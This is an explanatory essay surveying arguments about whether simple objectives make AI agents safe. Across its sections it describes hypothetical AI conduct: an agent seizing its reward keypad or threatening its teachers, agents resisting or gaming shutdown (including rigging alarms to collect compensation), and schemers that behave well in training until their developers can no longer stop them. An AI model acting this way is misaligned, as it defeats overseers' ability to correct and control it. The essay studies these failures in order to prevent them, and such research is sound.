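- understands when it is worth finding out which hypothesis is true
- has no strong initial bias against the keypad hypothesis
- can test the two hypotheses cheaply
- can probably do anything that nobody has a theoretical reason to rule out, provided it has enough different actions available
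- can beat weaker opponents at any game it is possible to win, including a struggle over the keypad

The assumption about bias is partly about simplicity. For a program that has only ever seen chessboards, "winning brings reward" is much shorter than a description of the computer that records the wins, so a preference for short hypotheses would favour the intended goal. The same preference gives much less protection with a robot that already has a detailed model of its owner's house, because the robot needs few extra bits to describe the keypad.

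Some researchers object that a system trained with rewards need not pursue reward. Training reinforces whatever behaviour led to the reward, so the robot might come to value tidy gardens, just as most people don't devote their lives to stimulating their own brains. Cohen replies that an agent that can quickly master unfamiliar games has to work out what brings reward in each one, and is likely to use the same strategy elsewhere. The objection doesn't apply to AIXI, which maximises reward by definition. Whether it applies to a trained network depends on what training produces, which we can't determine from AIXI's equation.

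Because they knew the cause of the problem, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter could design an agent, BoMAI, to avoid it. BoMAI works on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It maximizes only the reward from the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves. The episode is over by the time BoMAI could affect the outside world, so taking over the world would not increase that reward. BoMAI also defers to a human mentor when it expects to learn a lot by doing so. Cohen and colleagues prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor. Under a further assumption, which they test empirically, it also eventually learns that events outside the room don't affect its reward.

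BoMAI's objective is about as short as AIXI's. Its added safety comes from the room, the door and the time limit, which make the overall design longer. Like AIXI, BoMAI would need far too much computing power to run.

### When the simplest hypothesis contains someone else

Another possible flaw in AIXI comes from Solomonoff's prior, which gives more weight to shorter programs. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that the prior could be "malign", meaning that agents inside some of the programs might deliberately influence its predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument.

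Solomonoff's prior penalises long programs but not slow ones, so a very short program can simulate a universe, and intelligent beings might evolve there. They could work out that people elsewhere rely on the prior, then simulate those people's observations to predict them accurately. Once their accurate predictions had gained them weight in the prior, they could give false ones just before a decision they wanted to influence.

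Xu estimates that a universe capable of producing such beings might take 10 to 1,000 bytes to describe. Anyone using the prior for an important decision would already have perhaps a million bytes of observations, so the remaining candidate programs would be at least that long. Describing the extra universe would take up at most 0.1% of that length.

Xu argues that "predict correctly, then cheat" need not be a longer program than "predict correctly", because the inhabitants would think of cheating themselves, without anyone writing it into the program. Xu also argues that even if beings in different universes want different things, their influence might not cancel out. Those in the simplest universe might have most of the influence, or beings in only a few universes might care about any particular decision.

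*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) explains why Cole Wyeth, who studies AIXI, became more sympathetic to the argument. Wyeth says Solomonoff's method doesn't assume that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. A program that describes our universe must therefore also specify which part of it, among all the stars and dust clouds, supplies the observations. Beings in another universe who wanted to influence decisions would simulate only places with decision-makers, so a program describing their simulation could specify the source of the observations more briefly. But these beings would have to live in a simple universe, evolve early, have enormous computing power and care about other universes. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

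A commenter on Wyeth's post expects the argument to fail because Solomonoff's method "looks and feels really natural and robust to me". That feeling alone is weak evidence, but the commenter also cites the theorem that limits the method's total expected error. The limit may be too loose to help. If the shortest program for the true process is a million bits long, the theorem allows a total squared error of about 350,000. The error at any one step is at most 1, so this leaves room for a great many badly wrong predictions, including at important moments.

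A short program can contain agents with elaborate plans, so a preference for short programs doesn't exclude such agents. This problem may not be limited to Solomonoff's prior. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi makes a more general argument that doesn't depend on that prior. If this argument is right, replacing the prior with a more complicated one might not solve the problem.

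### Short fixes for the off switch

An agent that maximises reward usually has a reason to avoid being switched off. Suppose a factory agent scores one point per widget. It expects to make 6 widgets today if it keeps running and none if someone presses its off switch. If the chance of a press is 50%, its expected score is 3. Disabling the switch would raise that to 6.

Utility indifference is a simple fix. If the switch is pressed, the designers give the agent the score it would otherwise have expected. The agent then expects 6 either way and gains nothing by disabling the switch. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes such methods as "relatively simple manipulations" that designers can apply even to a reward too complex for people to understand. In principle, they would also work on an agent much more capable than its overseers.

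In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong looked for a way to design an agent that shuts down when told to, doesn't try to prevent or cause that command, and passes these dispositions on to any system it builds. None of the proposals they considered clearly met all these requirements. For example, an agent that is indifferent to shutdown has no reason to keep its off switch working or to give its successors one, and if its goal were to make widgets, it would dismantle the switch to make one more from the wiring.

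Another problem is that compensation makes the agent ignore the chance of a press. Let *p* be that chance and *N* the agent's expected score if nobody presses the switch. Compensation makes a press worth *N* as well, so the total expected score is (1 − *p*)*N* + *pN* = *N*. The agent therefore tries to raise *N*, which is an average over only the days when nobody presses the switch.

Suppose the agent makes 10 widgets on a good day and 2 on a day when a machine breaks, and half of all days are bad. Then *N* is 6. If the agent rigs an alarm so that the operator presses the switch whenever the machine breaks, only good days pass without a press, and *N* rises to 10. The agent then receives 10 in compensation on the bad days too, so it gains by arranging to be switched off half the time. Designers could remove this incentive by calculating the compensation differently, but the agent would still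 have no reason to keep the switch working.

Philosopher Elliott Thornley has since proved a more general result about shutdown. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains, Thornley makes several standard-looking assumptions about rational agents, such as that their preferences are transitive, that they prefer higher chances of better outcomes, and that they plan by reasoning backwards from the end. Under these assumptions, agents that think they can do more good by staying on will prevent shutdown, and agents that think the opposite will cause it. The result doesn't depend on whether their objectives are short.

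Thornley's own proposal, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to give agents incomplete preferences by training them to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent would prefer 4 widgets in one day to 3 widgets in one day, but would have no preference between either of these and 8 widgets in two days. This differs from indifference, because an agent indifferent between 3 widgets in one day and 8 in two would prefer 4 in one day to 8 in two, since the extra widget would break the tie.

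Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent will maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to run for each length of time. Suppose blocking the switch would leave the agent with 3 widgets instead of 4 if it ran for one day, and 7 instead of 8 if it ran for two. Blocking leaves it worse off in both cases, so it won't block the switch, even if doing so makes a second day more likely. But it still has no reason to give up a widget to repair a broken switch.

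The rule takes one sentence to state, but the resulting preferences are more complicated than a utility function, which ranks all outcomes on a single scale. Thornley's agent needs a separate scale for each length of time, but these more complicated preferences are probably safer.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) describes a way to modify nearly any goal so that the agent accepts updates to it. The agent predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could prevent updates without losing any reward, then chooses by that prediction without looking further ahead. Because the prediction already assumes the agent can prevent updates, the agent gains nothing by actually preventing them. The method should work on long-term goals as well as short-term ones.

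### Corrigibility as the only goal

All these fixes are meant to stop an agent with other goals from resisting correction. Max Harms would remove the other goals. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025), Potham and Harms apply this idea to large general-purpose models, whose overriding objective would be to empower designated people to guide, correct and control them.

The main argument for making corrigibility the single target is that any other goal can compete with it. If a system wants to cure malaria and also to accept correction, it has a reason to resist a correction that would slow its work on malaria. A system that wants only to be corrigible works on malaria because its overseers asked it to, and it loses nothing when they tell it to stop. *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024) warns that AI companies are on course to give their systems goals that conflict with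 corrigibility.

The argument supports having no competing goals, which isn't the same as having a short objective. Other methods, such as Nayebi's strict ranking, may also stop goals from competing.

Yudkowsky has long held that corrigibility conflicts with being a capable agent, because agents that are good at achieving goals usually find it useful to stay switched on, gain power and keep their goals unchanged. Harms agrees that this tendency exists, but thinks it comes mostly from having goals other than corrigibility. Some people instead take Yudkowsky's claim to mean that even the simplest mathematical description of corrigibility is complicated. Making corrigibility an agent's only goal doesn't answer that claim, and what happened to Harms's own formula is some evidence for it.

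Harms proposed that an AI should maximise people's "power". The formula scores how well things turn out, by some set of values, when a person acts on those values. It then subtracts the score, by the same values, when the person acts on a different, randomly drawn set. The difference was supposed to measure how much a person's choices matter. In 2025 Harms realised that an AI could increase it by making things turn out terribly when the person acts on the randomly drawn values.

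In a simplified version, a person wants tea or coffee with equal probability. The right drink is worth 1, the wrong drink 0 and a ruined world −10. The first number comes from an imaginary case where the person asks for the drink that the score favours, whatever they really want. The second comes from a case where they ask for the drink they want, while the score favours one picked at random.

| AI's policy | First number | Second number | "Power" |
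|---|---|---|---|
| Always serve the drink requested | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Serve it only if the person doesn't really want it, and otherwise ruin the world | −4.5 | −10 | 5.5 |

The second policy scores 11 times as high. Real people usually ask for what they want, so this AI would usually ruin the world. Removing the subtraction would fix this error, but might encourage the AI to gather power whenever its instructions were unclear.

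Harms also came to doubt that developers could start with a nearly corrigible system and improve it step by step. Jeremy Gillen, who argues against Harms in *AI Corrigibility Debate*, helped prompt this doubt. Fixing a small flaw in behaviour may require a large change to the network, which could make the system much less corrigible. Harms compares testing to fixing a noisy engine. The noise may stop while the fault remains, and without a good theory of engines nobody knows what else to check. A mechanic can drive the car to find out whether the repair worked, but a mistake with a very powerful AI might be irreversible.

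Harms still thinks corrigibility is the best target available if companies insist on building such systems, though waiting would be wiser. Corrigibility remains largely untested. According to the notes to Robert Wiblin's interview with Harms, recorded in October 2025, there had been essentially no benchmarks, training runs or experimental papers on the idea.

### Leaving out the agent

A more drastic simplification is to build a system that doesn't pursue goals in the world. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their "Scientist AI", which they describe as "safe by design", would develop theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities instead of taking actions. It could help human scientists with research, or act as a guardrail by estimating whether an action proposed by another AI would cause harm.

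If the design works as intended, it removes the incentive behind AIXI's worst behaviour. A system that doesn't pursue reward has no reason to seize a keypad, and one that is indifferent to being switched off needs no compensation for it. This is a better argument for the design's safety than its brevity, because the design leaves out the part of AIXI that causes the harm.

But a system without goals can still be part of one that has them. Someone could repeatedly ask a Scientist AI which step is most likely to make them rich, and have a simple program carry out each answer. A Scientist AI used as a guardrail would also affect the world, since an action goes ahead only if the Scientist AI predicts little harm. The malign-prior argument is about prediction, so removing the reward from AIXI doesn't answer it. A practical system wouldn't use Solomonoff's prior exactly, and the argument may fail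 anyway, but showing that a system only predicts isn't enough to show that it is safe. The developers would also have to confirm that training had produced a system without goals.

### What a derivable flaw is worth

Some researchers value simple, exact designs because people can work out how they would fail. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter say that with a clear design principle "we don't have to guess which agents are safe". They propose an agent that judges possible futures by its current reward function. Such an agent would see no point in rewriting that function to give higher scores, because its current function wouldn't value the result. People can also foresee a likely side effect: unless the designers prevent it, the agent may resist attempts to correct its reward function.

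AIXI supports this view. Hutter recognised that the agent might threaten its teachers long before anyone could build anything like it. Cohen and colleagues could then identify the assumptions behind the problem and design BoMAI so that they did not hold. This would be much harder for an agent whose behaviour came from thousands of informal rules.

These derivations are possible mainly because the designs are exact. "Be good" is shorter than AIXI's equation, but nobody can prove anything about an agent from those two words. When a design is exact, brevity does help, because there are fewer parts to keep track of.

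Flaws in even short, exact designs can go unnoticed for years. Harms's formula was public for about a year before Harms found the error, and Harms says none of the other researchers who read it seem to have noticed. AIXI's equation treats the agent as if it were outside the world, so it is hard to predict how AIXI would respond to damage to its own hardware. Researchers had long discussed such failures informally before Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, set out to define them precisely and prove that they occur. *AIXI Agent foundations*, a series of posts, predicts that many of these problems are fixable or won't arise in practice.

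AIXI has a long list of known failures partly because it is easy to analyse. A messier design might have a shorter list only because nobody can work out what it would do. These examples therefore don't show whether simple designs have more or fewer flaws than messy ones. The designs that researchers write about are also not a random sample, so nobody can use them to estimate how often simple designs are safe.

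A derivation also applies only to systems that match the design. Engineers who understood AIXI perfectly could still train a neural network on the same reward and get an agent that pursued something other than that reward.

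## Arguments about which goals training favours

Developers train a neural network by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, in small steps that raise its score. Many networks could earn the same high score, including some that pursue the specified objective and some that behave the same way during training but pursue something else. Experiments suggest that training has a simplicity bias, a tendency to settle on simpler functions among those that fit the data. Whether this bias makes AI safer depends on what the simplest learned goals are.

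### The simplest goal that earns a high score

Suppose a network wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run, and understands that its developers will change its goal if they dislike its behaviour. Its best plan is to scheme, doing what they want until they can no longer stop it. The same plan would work for a network that wanted stamps or gold coins. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argues in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) that training could therefore produce a schemer with whichever long-term goal is simplest.

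Hubinger compares three kinds of network to three people who follow the Bible perfectly, so God couldn't tell them apart by watching their behaviour. Jesus wants the same things as God. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says. Blaise Pascal would rather study mathematics, but obeys for fear of hell.

Hubinger assumes that training is demanding enough that any successful network must have a good model of the world, including what its developers want, and plan well. If a network consists of a model of the world, a planning procedure and a goal, only the goal can make one kind of network longer than another. The network like Jesus has to contain the whole specified objective. The one like Luther needs only an instruction for finding out what the developers want, but the instruction has to be right. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a very short instruction for finding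 its mother, but the instruction fails if the first thing it sees is a person. The network like Pascal can have any long-term goal.

In an invented example, the specified objective takes 1,000 bits to describe, a reliable instruction for finding it takes 200, and the shortest long-term goal takes 20. If each extra bit halved a network's chance of emerging from training, as each extra bit halves a program's weight in Solomonoff's method, a schemer with that goal would be 2^180 times as probable as the next most likely network, the one that follows the instruction. But if the specified objective took only 25 bits, the schemer would be just 32 times as probable as a network that pursued that objective.

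Hubinger's argument makes a simple *learned* goal a warning sign when the specified objective is complicated, but it also gives developers a reason to prefer a simple *specified* objective. Hubinger guesses that networks trained only to predict text won't scheme, mainly because prediction is such a simple objective. Further training to win people's approval gives them a more complicated target. This advantage of simple objectives protects only against scheming, not against leaving something important out of the objective.

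Hubinger also sees a disadvantage for schemers. They have to keep working out that good behaviour serves their goals, which takes computation that the other networks can skip. If training favours fast algorithms as well as short ones, the preference for speed counts against schemers even though the preference for shortness favours them.

The argument from simplicity also assumes that the order in which a network learns things makes little difference to the result. Hubinger leans slightly towards this assumption, but expects scheming even if it is false. A network that has learned to like gold coins could improve gradually as training corrected its idea of what the developers want. Or training could extend its liking for coins from the current game to the whole future. This small change would give a network that understood its situation a reason to behave perfectly at once.

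### How much a goal costs

Carlsmith agrees that schemers can probably have simpler goals, other things being equal, but thinks the difference may be very small. He distinguishes three meanings of "simple". Re-writing simplicity is the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten in a programming language such as Python, so it depends on the language. Parameter simplicity is how few parameters the network uses for the algorithm. Trivial simplicity just means being more probable to begin with, so people who call scheming "simple" because many goals lead to it may only be restating that scheming is likely.

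Carlsmith mostly uses parameter simplicity, because there is a reason training would favour it. If a network needs fewer parameters to represent its goal, it can use the rest to raise its score in other ways. The strength of this argument depends on how many parameters a simple goal would save.

Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a schemer's simpler goal could save in a network with a trillion parameters. Suppose the network uses at most 1% of them, or 10 billion, to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and that it has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes about a million parameters on average. Even if a schemer's goal took only one parameter, leaving out honesty would save 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the network.

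But a schemer also has to understand honesty well enough to fake it, so both kinds of network already have the concept in their model of the world. An honest network needs only a goal that points to this concept, something like "pursue that". Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent things. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but it isn't obvious that someone who understands both needs a more complicated mind to pursue wabi-sabi than to pursue pleasure.

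Pointers might still differ a little in length. If a network stored its concepts in a numbered list, pointing at number 15 would take fewer bits than pointing at number 125,355. Carlsmith supposes that the list has 2^50 entries, about a million billion, so 50 bits are enough to give each entry its own number. At one parameter per bit, pointing at a typical concept would take at most 50 more parameters than pointing at the simplest one, and 50 parameters are one twenty-billionth of the network.

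Whether 50 parameters is a small number depends on how the simplicity bias works. If simplicity matters because spare parameters can raise the score, 50 will hardly ever make a difference. But if every extra bit halves a network's probability, 50 bits reduce it by a factor of about a million billion. Carlsmith finds the first explanation more compelling and doesn't assume the second. He and Hubinger therefore disagree less about the size of goals than about how strongly training responds to small differences in size.

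In Hubinger's account, a schemer doesn't need to store a description of what its developers want, because it can work this out each time it runs. This suggests that a network trained under heavy pressure to be short might also work out most human concepts when it needs them instead of storing them, leaving nothing stored for a goal to point to. But today's language models seem to store many of these concepts.

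Carlsmith also argues that if training selects strongly for simple goals and the path it takes doesn't affect the result, it should produce a schemer with the simplest possible long-term goal, whatever the training was about. A network trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen. Carlsmith doubts this would happen. One could reply that concepts prominent in training are easier to turn into goals, but the specified objective is especially prominent, so it would be easier to turn into a goal too.

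A schemer plays along in training to protect its goal. But if training keeps replacing goals with simpler ones regardless of behaviour, playing along won't protect a goal that isn't already the simplest, so the network has less reason to scheme. The usual explanation of why simple functions do well is that patterns in the world tend to be simple. This doesn't carry over easily to goals, because there is no true goal for a network to discover.

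### Counting the goals

A related argument, made without reference to simplicity, is that far more goals lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour, so training will probably produce one that leads to scheming. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn to add.

They cite a network that researchers trained on 992 of the 100 million addition problems that use two numbers below 10,000. A function that gets those 992 right could give any of 19,999 answers to each of the others, so almost all such functions fail on new problems. The network nevertheless learned to solve new problems. Networks can also learn functions that fail. Other researchers rewarded networks for failing on new data, and got networks that were nearly perfect on the training data but no better than chance elsewhere.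 Ordinary training avoids such networks, even though vast numbers of them exist.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that people should give all possibilities equal probability when they have no reason to favour any. The probabilities it gives depend on how one lists the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with an old puzzle, which is to find the probability that a random straight line from edge to edge of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners touch the circle. The probability is 1/3 if the line's two ends are chosen at random, 1/2 if the line crosses a random radius at right angles at a random point, and 1/4 if the line's midpoint is chosen at random inside the circle. It is at least as unclear what choosing a goal at random means.

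One commenter on that post answered that friendly goals take up a tiny share of almost any space of possibilities. The post's author replied that most possible DNA sequences for a creature as clever as a mouse would produce something without legs, but evolution often produces legs. The author still thinks counting arguments provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how training works.

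Hubinger responds that one should count programs or networks instead of functions. Suppose programs are 30 bits long. A program that adds correctly needs 10 of those bits, and the other 20 can be anything, so there are about a million versions of it. A program that memorises the examples and then does something arbitrary needs 28 bits, so there are only 4 versions of it. Even with 1,000 different arbitrary behaviours, there are only 4,000 such programs. On this count, the simple function has far more programs than all the arbitrary ones combined, so the argument no longer implies that networks will fail to generalise.

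Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, made the same point in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, describing the counting and simplicity arguments as two forms of one argument. A specification that leaves the goal open is shorter than one that says "helpfulness", and many more goals fit it. But Byrnes's version works only if the network is already capable of scheming, because that capability makes almost any goal compatible with good behaviour in training. Byrnes accepts that counting goals provides negligible evidence of danger if scheming is ruled out for other reasons, and says the CoinRun agents were far from capable of scheming.

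Belrose and Pope also object to counting goals because a network may not have a goal distinct from the rest of its behaviour. They imagine a hospital system that generates many surgical plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. One could call avoiding lawsuits its goal. But if it searched through far more plans, they would expect it to find plans that exploit the classifier's quirks, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, and not to blackmail the hospital's managers. So even a simple objective inside a network need not make the whole system pursue that objective cleverly. This argument is plausible for a system that only scores plans, but less so for one that developers train to pursue goals over many steps. Mixed and messy motives also don't rule out scheming, since people have such motives and some people scheme.

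They also argue that the known biases of neural networks count against scheming. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. They put the chance that scheming emerges by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less, which is very low given that their argument mostly removes reasons to expect scheming. Carlsmith compares the situation to guessing where a stranger ate in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. The guess "Chinese" may be wrong, but without knowing the stranger's tastes it would be odd to be confident of anything else. Evidence about those tastes would be a better guide than the number of restaurants, but there is still little comparable evidence about which goals training favours in neural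 networks.

Simplicity may also favour other kinds of misaligned system. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) says there are, in some sense, vastly more schemers than "fitness-seekers", systems that directly want reward or something close to it. But Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that reward is a simple goal too, and that wanting it doesn't require the extra reasoning that scheming does. So a preference for simple algorithms could disfavour scheming without favouring the goal the developers intended.

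### Whether the simplest fit is the wrong one

The dispute resumed after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. According to the book's website, an AI might not pursue what its developers trained it to pursue "because there are many ways to perform well in training". A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay objected that this ignores the simplicity bias. The commenter argued that astronomically many functions fit the training data but most are complicated, so the important question is whether the *simplest* one is dangerous.

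The commenter pointed out that the CoinRun agent stopped running past the coin once researchers moved the coin in a couple of per cent of its training levels. The agent could have learned a bizarre rule that also fit the altered levels, but it learned to get the coin. Language models likewise follow instructions in other languages after developers train them on instructions in English.

Another commenter replied that, under any reasonable account of the simplicity bias, simple functions that generalise badly still far outnumber those that generalise well. The critic asked why deep learning then works for anything.

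The critic did not think advanced AI was safe. The simplest function that fits the data may still be the wrong one if the data are wrong, as when raters always prefer longer answers. Some of the book's defenders saw the objection as a quibble, since nobody knows how to choose data that would make a superintelligent system care about people. But the two explanations call for different remedies. If networks learn a more or less arbitrary function from among those that fit, better data won't help much. If they reliably learn the simplest one, developers can look for the cases it gets wrong and add them to the data, as they did with the coin.

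That remedy depends on developers seeing the mistake. An agent that runs past the coin shows them what it has learned, but a capable schemer would get the coin wherever they put it. The CoinRun result is therefore good evidence about systems that can't scheme, but much weaker evidence about those that can.

### Does intelligence simplify goals?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has used Yudkowsky's ideas to set out a different argument that very intelligent systems will end up with simple and worthless goals. He calls the argument plausible without endorsing it. It starts from the idea that intelligence involves compression. Someone who recognises a cat in a photograph no longer needs to remember every pixel, and a scientific law replaces a long list of observations. So as an AI becomes more intelligent, its internal representations, including those of its goals, should become more compressed.

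Ngo then suggests that the simplest goals would be decomposable and broad in scope. A goal is decomposable if one can score each small part of the world separately and add up the scores, without considering how the parts interact. A broad goal such as "make as many of these as possible everywhere you can reach" has fewer awkward cases than the same goal limited to "this room", which needs a definition of a room that covers doorways and half-built walls. A system with a decomposable, broad goal would do best by finding the small pattern that scores highest for the resources it uses and filling the universe with copies of it. Yudkowsky calls such patterns "squiggles".

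Training might not prevent this. Once a system behaves well for strategic reasons, its behaviour hardly depends on its goal. Pressure towards simplicity could then keep changing the goal without the developers noticing. Ngo compares such a system to a utilitarian who starts out valuing honesty, dignity and kindness, decides that they matter only as means to pleasure, and ends up wanting to fill the universe with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

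Ngo raises several objections to this argument. Compressed knowledge can be hard to use. Chemists could in principle derive chemistry from physics, but they still remember facts about chemistry because deriving them takes too long. A park ranger who learns about evolution still remembers the animals in the park, but better understands how the facts about them fit together. Ngo therefore makes the weaker claim that intelligence makes representations better *organised*, with a few basic principles at the top.

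The pressure that simplifies beliefs might also not apply to goals, since only beliefs have to match the world. Ngo replies that beliefs and goals are not clearly distinct, and that an agent with many conflicting goals will struggle to act coherently and handle unfamiliar cases. Finally, people may use other tools to keep an AI's goals from drifting, and AI systems may also resist the drift.

Ngo's critics say he confuses a simpler description of a goal with a simpler goal. Suppose an AI's goal is to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers 1 to 10. Once it learns the concept of an even number, it can describe its goal as "pick an even number". The description is shorter, but the AI still picks from the same numbers. Greater intelligence would shorten the description of nearly every goal in this way, without giving the AI any reason to change its goal.

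Ngo answers with the example of someone who believes the earth is flat and wants to reach its edge. Once this person learns that the earth is round, the old goal becomes very complicated to state, because it requires describing an imaginary world with different physics and faked photographs from space. It is more natural to adopt a new goal, such as going into space or reaching the poles. In a less extreme case, someone who cared about "air" as a basic substance would discover that it is a mixture, mostly of nitrogen and oxygen, and would have to decide which other mixtures count.

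The example shows that learning can force an agent to revise a goal, but not that the revisions lead towards squiggles. Going into space and reaching the poles both preserve something of the explorer's original ambition. Many goals also need no revision, as people who learn how nerves work don't usually stop caring about pain. Another critic observed that a dog seems to have more complex goals than a single-celled organism, and that brilliant mathematicians want to prove theorems that other people can't understand. More intelligent creatures may represent each goal more simply but have more goals.

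If a goal's simplicity depends on an agent's concepts, the length of its English description is a poor guide to how simple it is for an AI. Carlsmith remarks that "threat" seems a simple idea to people and "hydrogen" doesn't, probably because threats mattered more in human evolution. Hydrogen might be simpler for a system whose concepts came from physics. A developer relying on simplicity to make training favour a safe goal would need to know which concepts the network uses.

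### From a simple goal to seeking power

A network that wanted only hydrogen would be harmless if it never acted on a large scale. The reason to expect large-scale action is instrumental convergence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that some things, such as resources and staying switched on, are useful for almost any final goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, and the second is that many agents would therefore pursue it. The third, which is much stronger and which the argument for catastrophe needs, is that they would pursue power even to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad would find money useful for many goals but wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter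 too.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to give part of the thesis a mathematical basis in 2021. In a simplified version of their argument, an agent can either shut down or stay on and choose between two rooms. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Shutting down has the highest reward in two of them, and one of the rooms does in the other four, so "most" rewards favour staying on. With more rooms, the majority would be larger.

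Thorstad replies that one could replace the shutdown state with a "Dreamland" of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, that the agent can never leave. With ten of these, a Dreamland state would rank first in five-sixths of the orders. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to go there, so offering them a Dreamland would be an easy way to make AI safe. If that seems too easy because an intelligent agent would see that all the sheep-counting is much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

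Thorstad also objects that we can learn little from shuffling rewards about which rewards training is likely to produce. A person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her isn't lucky to have avoided the opposite preference, even though that preference is just as easy to write down. Thorstad expects systems trained on vast amounts of human text to understand why they shouldn't seize power, and reports that GPT-4o, an older model, refused a suggestion to give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. This is weak evidence, because a scheming system would also refuse, and a system can understand what people want without pursuing it.

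Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds an element of truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but thinks the claim may be of limited use for prediction because we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its final goals. The claim is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

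Simplicity matters to Thorstad's bank example as well. Most people refrain from robbing banks because they care about several things, and an agent that cared only about hydrogen would have no such reason to refrain. Adding helium and fifteen other gases to its goal wouldn't give it one. The agent would need to care about people or about the means it uses, and both simple and complex goals can include or lack that concern.

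## Experiments on which rule a network learns when several fit

Researchers can find out which rule a network has learned by training it on examples that several rules fit, then testing it on examples where the rules disagree. Most of these experiments use small networks and simple material such as handwritten digits and mazes, so they are better evidence about how training selects among rules than about the goals of a powerful system.

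### Measuring the simplicity bias

Neural networks tend to compute simple functions even before training. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) studied a network with seven inputs and one output, each either 0 or 1. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a list of 128 zeros and ones describes everything the network does, and about 3 × 10^38 such lists are possible. The researchers set the network's parameters at random many times and recorded the resulting lists. They measured each list's complexity with a method that looks for repeated patterns, as zip software does. A list of zeros is very simple by this measure, and a list of coin tosses usually isn't.

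Some lists came up often, and all of those were simple. If every list were equally probable, the same one would hardly ever come up twice. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes the bias toward simple lists as exponential, which means that probability falls very steeply as complexity steadily rises.

This bias helps a network deal with inputs it hasn't seen. Suppose it learns the right output for 64 of the 128 inputs. 2^64 lists fit those outputs, and on average they get half of the remaining outputs right, which is no better than guessing. A network that favours simple lists will do much better if the true list is simple, such as "output 1 whenever the first input is 1". The researchers' trained network made more errors on unseen inputs when the true list was more complex. So the bias helps because the patterns people want networks to learn tend to be simple,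 which is the kind of fact about the subject that Sober asks for.

The bias also depends on how engineers set up the network. In a "chaotic" network, tiny differences between inputs grow at every layer. In the extreme case, the bias disappears and every function is equally probable.

### A network that ignored the better clue

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found that simplicity bias can be too strong. They made pictures by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. One class had a zero above a car, and the other had a one above a truck. A network could tell the classes apart by the digit, the vehicle or both.

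Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy on pictures that each contained a digit and a vehicle. When the researchers swapped the vehicles at random between pictures, the networks' answers hardly changed. When they swapped the digits instead, the networks did no better than chance. The networks had not used the vehicles, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on vehicles alone. Using both clues would have been more robust, since an attacker would have had to alter both.

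In experiments on numerical data instead of pictures, the researchers called a feature simpler if a boundary based on it needed fewer straight pieces to separate the two classes. One network could use one simple feature or any of 249 more complex ones, and it used only the simple one. In another test, the simple feature was right 95% of the time and the complex ones were always right. The networks still used the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. Removing that feature raised their score to 100%.

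*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that early demonstrations used partly artificial data because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. The 2020 study therefore shows that a network can rely on the simplest clue alone, but it does not show how often this happens with ordinary photographs, where clues are harder to separate.

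### The agent that ran past the coin

A similar preference may explain why the CoinRun agent ran past the coin after researchers moved it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained the agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. It received 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The levels varied enough to teach the agent to deal with enemies and obstacles, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in training.

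The share of coins an agent collects can make it look better than it is. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A program that just moved right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. The trained agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

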